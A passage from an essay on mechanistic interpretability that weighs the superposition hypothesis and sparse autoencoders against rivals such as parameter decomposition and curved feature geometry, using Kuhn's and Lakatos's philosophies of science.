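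Goodfire's position is similar in practice. In May 2026 it wrote that straight lines are not the universal "atoms" of what networks represent, but that SAEs remain useful if people keep their limits in mind. Its researchers recorded which latents were active on many activation vectors, grouped latents whose activity was statistically linked, and examined the shape each group spans. They found many curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B. They were using a tool built on assumption 4 to find exceptions to it, which makes sense only if the SAE is a way of describing the data. Leask and colleagues had taken much the same view when they advised choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

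Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, who apply the philosophy of science to interpretability, proposed in 2025 that the field's definition should include falsifiability, so that only falsifiable explanations of a network count. An explanation can meet that standard even if the vocabulary it uses does not. For example, the claim "This latent tracks Arabic script, and the model uses it to predict Arabic" could have turned out false when Bricken and colleagues removed the latent.

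Work on scaling laws and storage limits uses superposition as a theory. Most practical work with SAEs in 2025 and 2026 uses it as a description, and the successes or failures of that work are weak evidence about the theory.

### A crisis by Kuhn's standards

Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, assessed mechanistic interpretability ("mech interp") using a different philosophy of science, that of the historian Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm in Kuhn's sense is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Researchers solve puzzles within it until too many anomalies pile up. This leads to a crisis, in which they complain, turn to philosophy and question basic assumptions, and eventually most of them move to a new paradigm.

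Sharkey thinks interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and has had two smaller paradigms, or "waves", within it. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and studied single neurons, until polysemantic neurons brought it to a crisis. In his account, superposition and sparse dictionaries resolved that crisis in 2022 and began the second wave. By June 2025 he saw a second crisis. The anomalies he lists include feature geometry, splitting, absorption, multi-dimensional features, the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature", and uncertainty about what it means for a feature to be spread over several layers. He thinks the probing results of Smith and colleagues finally brought on the crisis.

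He called his reading "vague and handwavy" and accepted that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably say it has no paradigm yet. An earlier forum post reached roughly that conclusion by scoring the candidates out of five. Superposition got three for its evidence, four for generality and five for how much work could build on it. The idea that features are directions got two for generality and two for how much work could build on it, because people mostly invoked it after finding something linear. The post's author still thought superposition was essentially correct and was working with SAEs at the time.

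A Lakatosian reading differs in several ways. Kuhn's crisis is a condition of a community, and Lakatos complained that this made scientific change a matter for "mob psychology". For Lakatos, neither discontent nor a long list of anomalies shows that a programme is failing. What matters is whether the responses to them predict anything. The derivation of calendar geometry from word counts, with its two previously unreported consequences, appeared in 2026, in the middle of Sharkey's crisis. (It doesn't depend much on superposition, so it is a better advertisement for the field than for the hypothesis.)

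The probing results also matter differently under the two readings. Sharkey holds that disappointment with a tool can help end a paradigm. Under Lakatos's account, a failure counts against a theory only if the theory predicted success, and superposition doesn't predict that twenty latents are enough to recognise a harmful request.

However, Kuhn's account can accommodate Google DeepMind's proposal to change what counts as progress. Since a paradigm includes its standards, a Kuhnian can describe the proposal as part of a paradigm shift. Lakatos judges research by its novel predictions throughout, so his account does not cover researchers who decide that they want a different kind of result.

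### Taking apart the weights

Lakatos held that only a better theory can falsify an old one, so the more important question is whether there is a rival. Sharkey's candidate is parameter decomposition, a family of methods that he and his colleagues have developed. These methods decompose a network's weights, rather than its activation vectors as SAEs do. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* gives the motivation, which is that researchers have become better at reading the information that flows through a network than at understanding the machinery that processes it.

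Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and look for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

A network's weights can be split into components in infinitely many ways. The researchers want the split that gives the shortest description of what the network does. They require that the components sum to the real weights, that the network need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each be as simple as possible. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in one component, removing that component should change nothing on texts that do not involve the fact. Sharkey calls components that meet these conditions the network's mechanisms, and a feature is then any property of the input that activates a mechanism.

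This definition gives SAE users' splitting problem a different answer. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged, with "blue" along one axis and "square" along the other. An SAE can add a latent just for blue squares. A weight component just for blue squares would have to produce nothing for blue alone and nothing for square alone. But a matrix's response to a sum is the sum of its responses, so it would produce nothing for a blue square either. The linearity of the weights stops the decomposition from multiplying combinations. (The argument is looser when a ReLU follows, because a component may then produce small false signals that the ReLU removes.)

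Absorption is harder to exclude. Sharkey suggested that the requirement to sum to the real weights would probably prevent it as well. Take the same copying layer, with "starts with S" along the first axis and "short" along the second, so that the word "short" is (1, 1) and other S words are (1, 0). Here are two ways to divide the weights:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Needed on "short" | Needed on other S words |
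|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per feature | (1 0 / 0 0) | (0 0 / 0 1) | both | 1 |
| With absorption | (1 −1 / 0 0) | (0 1 / 0 1) | 2 | 1 |

Each bracket gives the two rows of a matrix. Both pairs add up to the copying matrix (1 0 / 0 1). In the second pair, component 1 produces nothing for "short", and component 2 produces the whole output. If "short" makes up 5% of tokens and other S words 20%, as in Chanin and colleagues' experiment, this absorbed pair uses an average of 0.25 components per token and the first pair uses 0.30. Minimality therefore favours absorption here, as sparsity does in an SAE.

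There is no such reward when a later matrix uses only the letter, because one component then works for both kinds of word. Whether absorption appears may therefore depend on how much of the network uses the letter separately, which an experiment could test.

### From toy networks to a small language model

The first method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including one with features in superposition. But Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called it impractical because it required too much computation and was too sensitive to training settings. Their replacement splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in its input and writes one direction to its output. A small helper network estimates how much each piece matters on a given input. Training then scales down the pieces estimated to be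 unimportant by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. Another group has since used an extended version to find interpretable pieces in GPT-2 small.

Random removal can miss errors that cancel. Suppose the method wrongly labels 100 pairs of pieces as unimportant, and the pieces in each pair contribute +5 and −5 to some output. If the training procedure removes a random fraction of each piece, the output typically changes by about 20. Deliberately removing only the negative pieces would change it by 500.

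In May 2026 Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, presented a version that searches for damaging removals of this kind, and applied it to a small language model. They successfully decomposed the attention layers, which move information between tokens and which SAEs have handled poorly. In the paper's forum summary, they report that the adversarial search seemed important for identifying which pieces the output depends on. They think this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of subnetworks that people have identified inside models.

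That last result is the closest the approach has come to producing a new fact. The approach's other advantages have not yet been demonstrated, and Sharkey himself stressed that it resolves the anomalies only "in theory".

For instance, he suggests that features lie where they do because particular mechanisms must later act on those regions of the space. This explanation is plausible, but parameter decomposition has not yet predicted any particular shape, whereas the theory based on word counts already predicts the shape and relative sizes of the rings of months.

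The claim that no mechanism can be missing also needs qualifying. The components sum to the whole network by construction, so there is no leftover error, as there is with an SAE. But a reader of Sharkey's post pointed out that a researcher might find many components that make sense and one large one that does not. The unexplained part would then be in that component instead of in an error.

Adam Shai objected that the approach isn't a new paradigm. He rewrote Sharkey's paragraphs with "activation" in place of "parameter" and found that they read just as well. Sharkey replied that he had never called it a new paradigm, and that it keeps most of the second wave's ideas because it is meant to fix that wave's anomalies.

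His reply suggests that parameter decomposition is compatible with the narrow core. A network whose mechanisms act on overlapping directions still has superposition, and the first method's toy tests included such a network. Parameter decomposition competes with the wide core, however, because it replaces the definite list of features (assumption 6) with a list of mechanisms, and the SAE (assumption 7) with a different tool.

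To outcompete SAEs, decomposition into mechanisms would have to succeed where they have failed. The most direct test is whether the number of units stops growing. SAEs keep finding new latents as the dictionary grows. If mechanisms are real units, a decomposition given far more components than it needs should leave the surplus unused, and the number in use should settle. A stable count in a language model would be a new fact that the SAE programme gives no reason to expect. The method would also have to work at scale, since researchers have trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, while the newest decomposition covers one small model.

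### Curves as the basic units

The other candidate still focuses on activations but drops the idea that their basic units are lines. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) collects examples of networks whose internal geometry matches structure in the world. Colours form a curved surface of hue, saturation and lightness, and models trained on genomes contain something like the tree of life. The series also describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that this geometry can give people finer control over models.

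Part of that hope has support. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues moved activation vectors along curves instead of straight lines and got cleaner, more targeted changes in behaviour. They stress that the shape of the activations matched the shape of the behaviour, which was not guaranteed. Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiments limit what we can conclude from this, since a smooth path close to the output can produce smooth changes whether or not the points along it mean anything.

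New tools treat curves as basic units. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun break activations into subspaces of several dimensions instead of single directions. They report that most concepts in the vision models they studied are multi-dimensional, and that their method gives a more compact description than single directions do. Engels and colleagues, by contrast, found very few multi-dimensional concepts when they searched language models. The difference may arise because images contain more continuous quantities than text, such as size, angle and lighting.

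Bhalla and colleagues found that one concept was diluted across many latents. An account that starts from manifolds explains this, but the 2022 version of superposition does not.

The claim that concepts are manifolds is at greater risk than superposition of becoming a mere description. Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve, so "this concept is a manifold" rules out nothing until someone specifies how many dimensions the manifold has and what the points between the known ones should mean. Olah's question about midnight on Tuesday was a test of this kind. The days of the week failed it under controls. The numbers in the addition module would be a good next case, because the model uses their shape to do arithmetic.

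The account does not replace the narrow core either. Engels and colleagues' formula still adds the contributions of different features and assumes that there are more features than dimensions, with each feature in its own small subspace. Goodfire's researchers have not yet offered their own derivation of how loss falls with width, which is the best evidence for assumption 2. Neither candidate so far meets Lakatos's conditions for superseding superposition, and the one that comes closest to replacing superposition's methods has mostly kept its picture of how networks store things. Of the options Mendel listed in 2024, this fits a theory added to superposition better than the outright replacement he thought quite likely.
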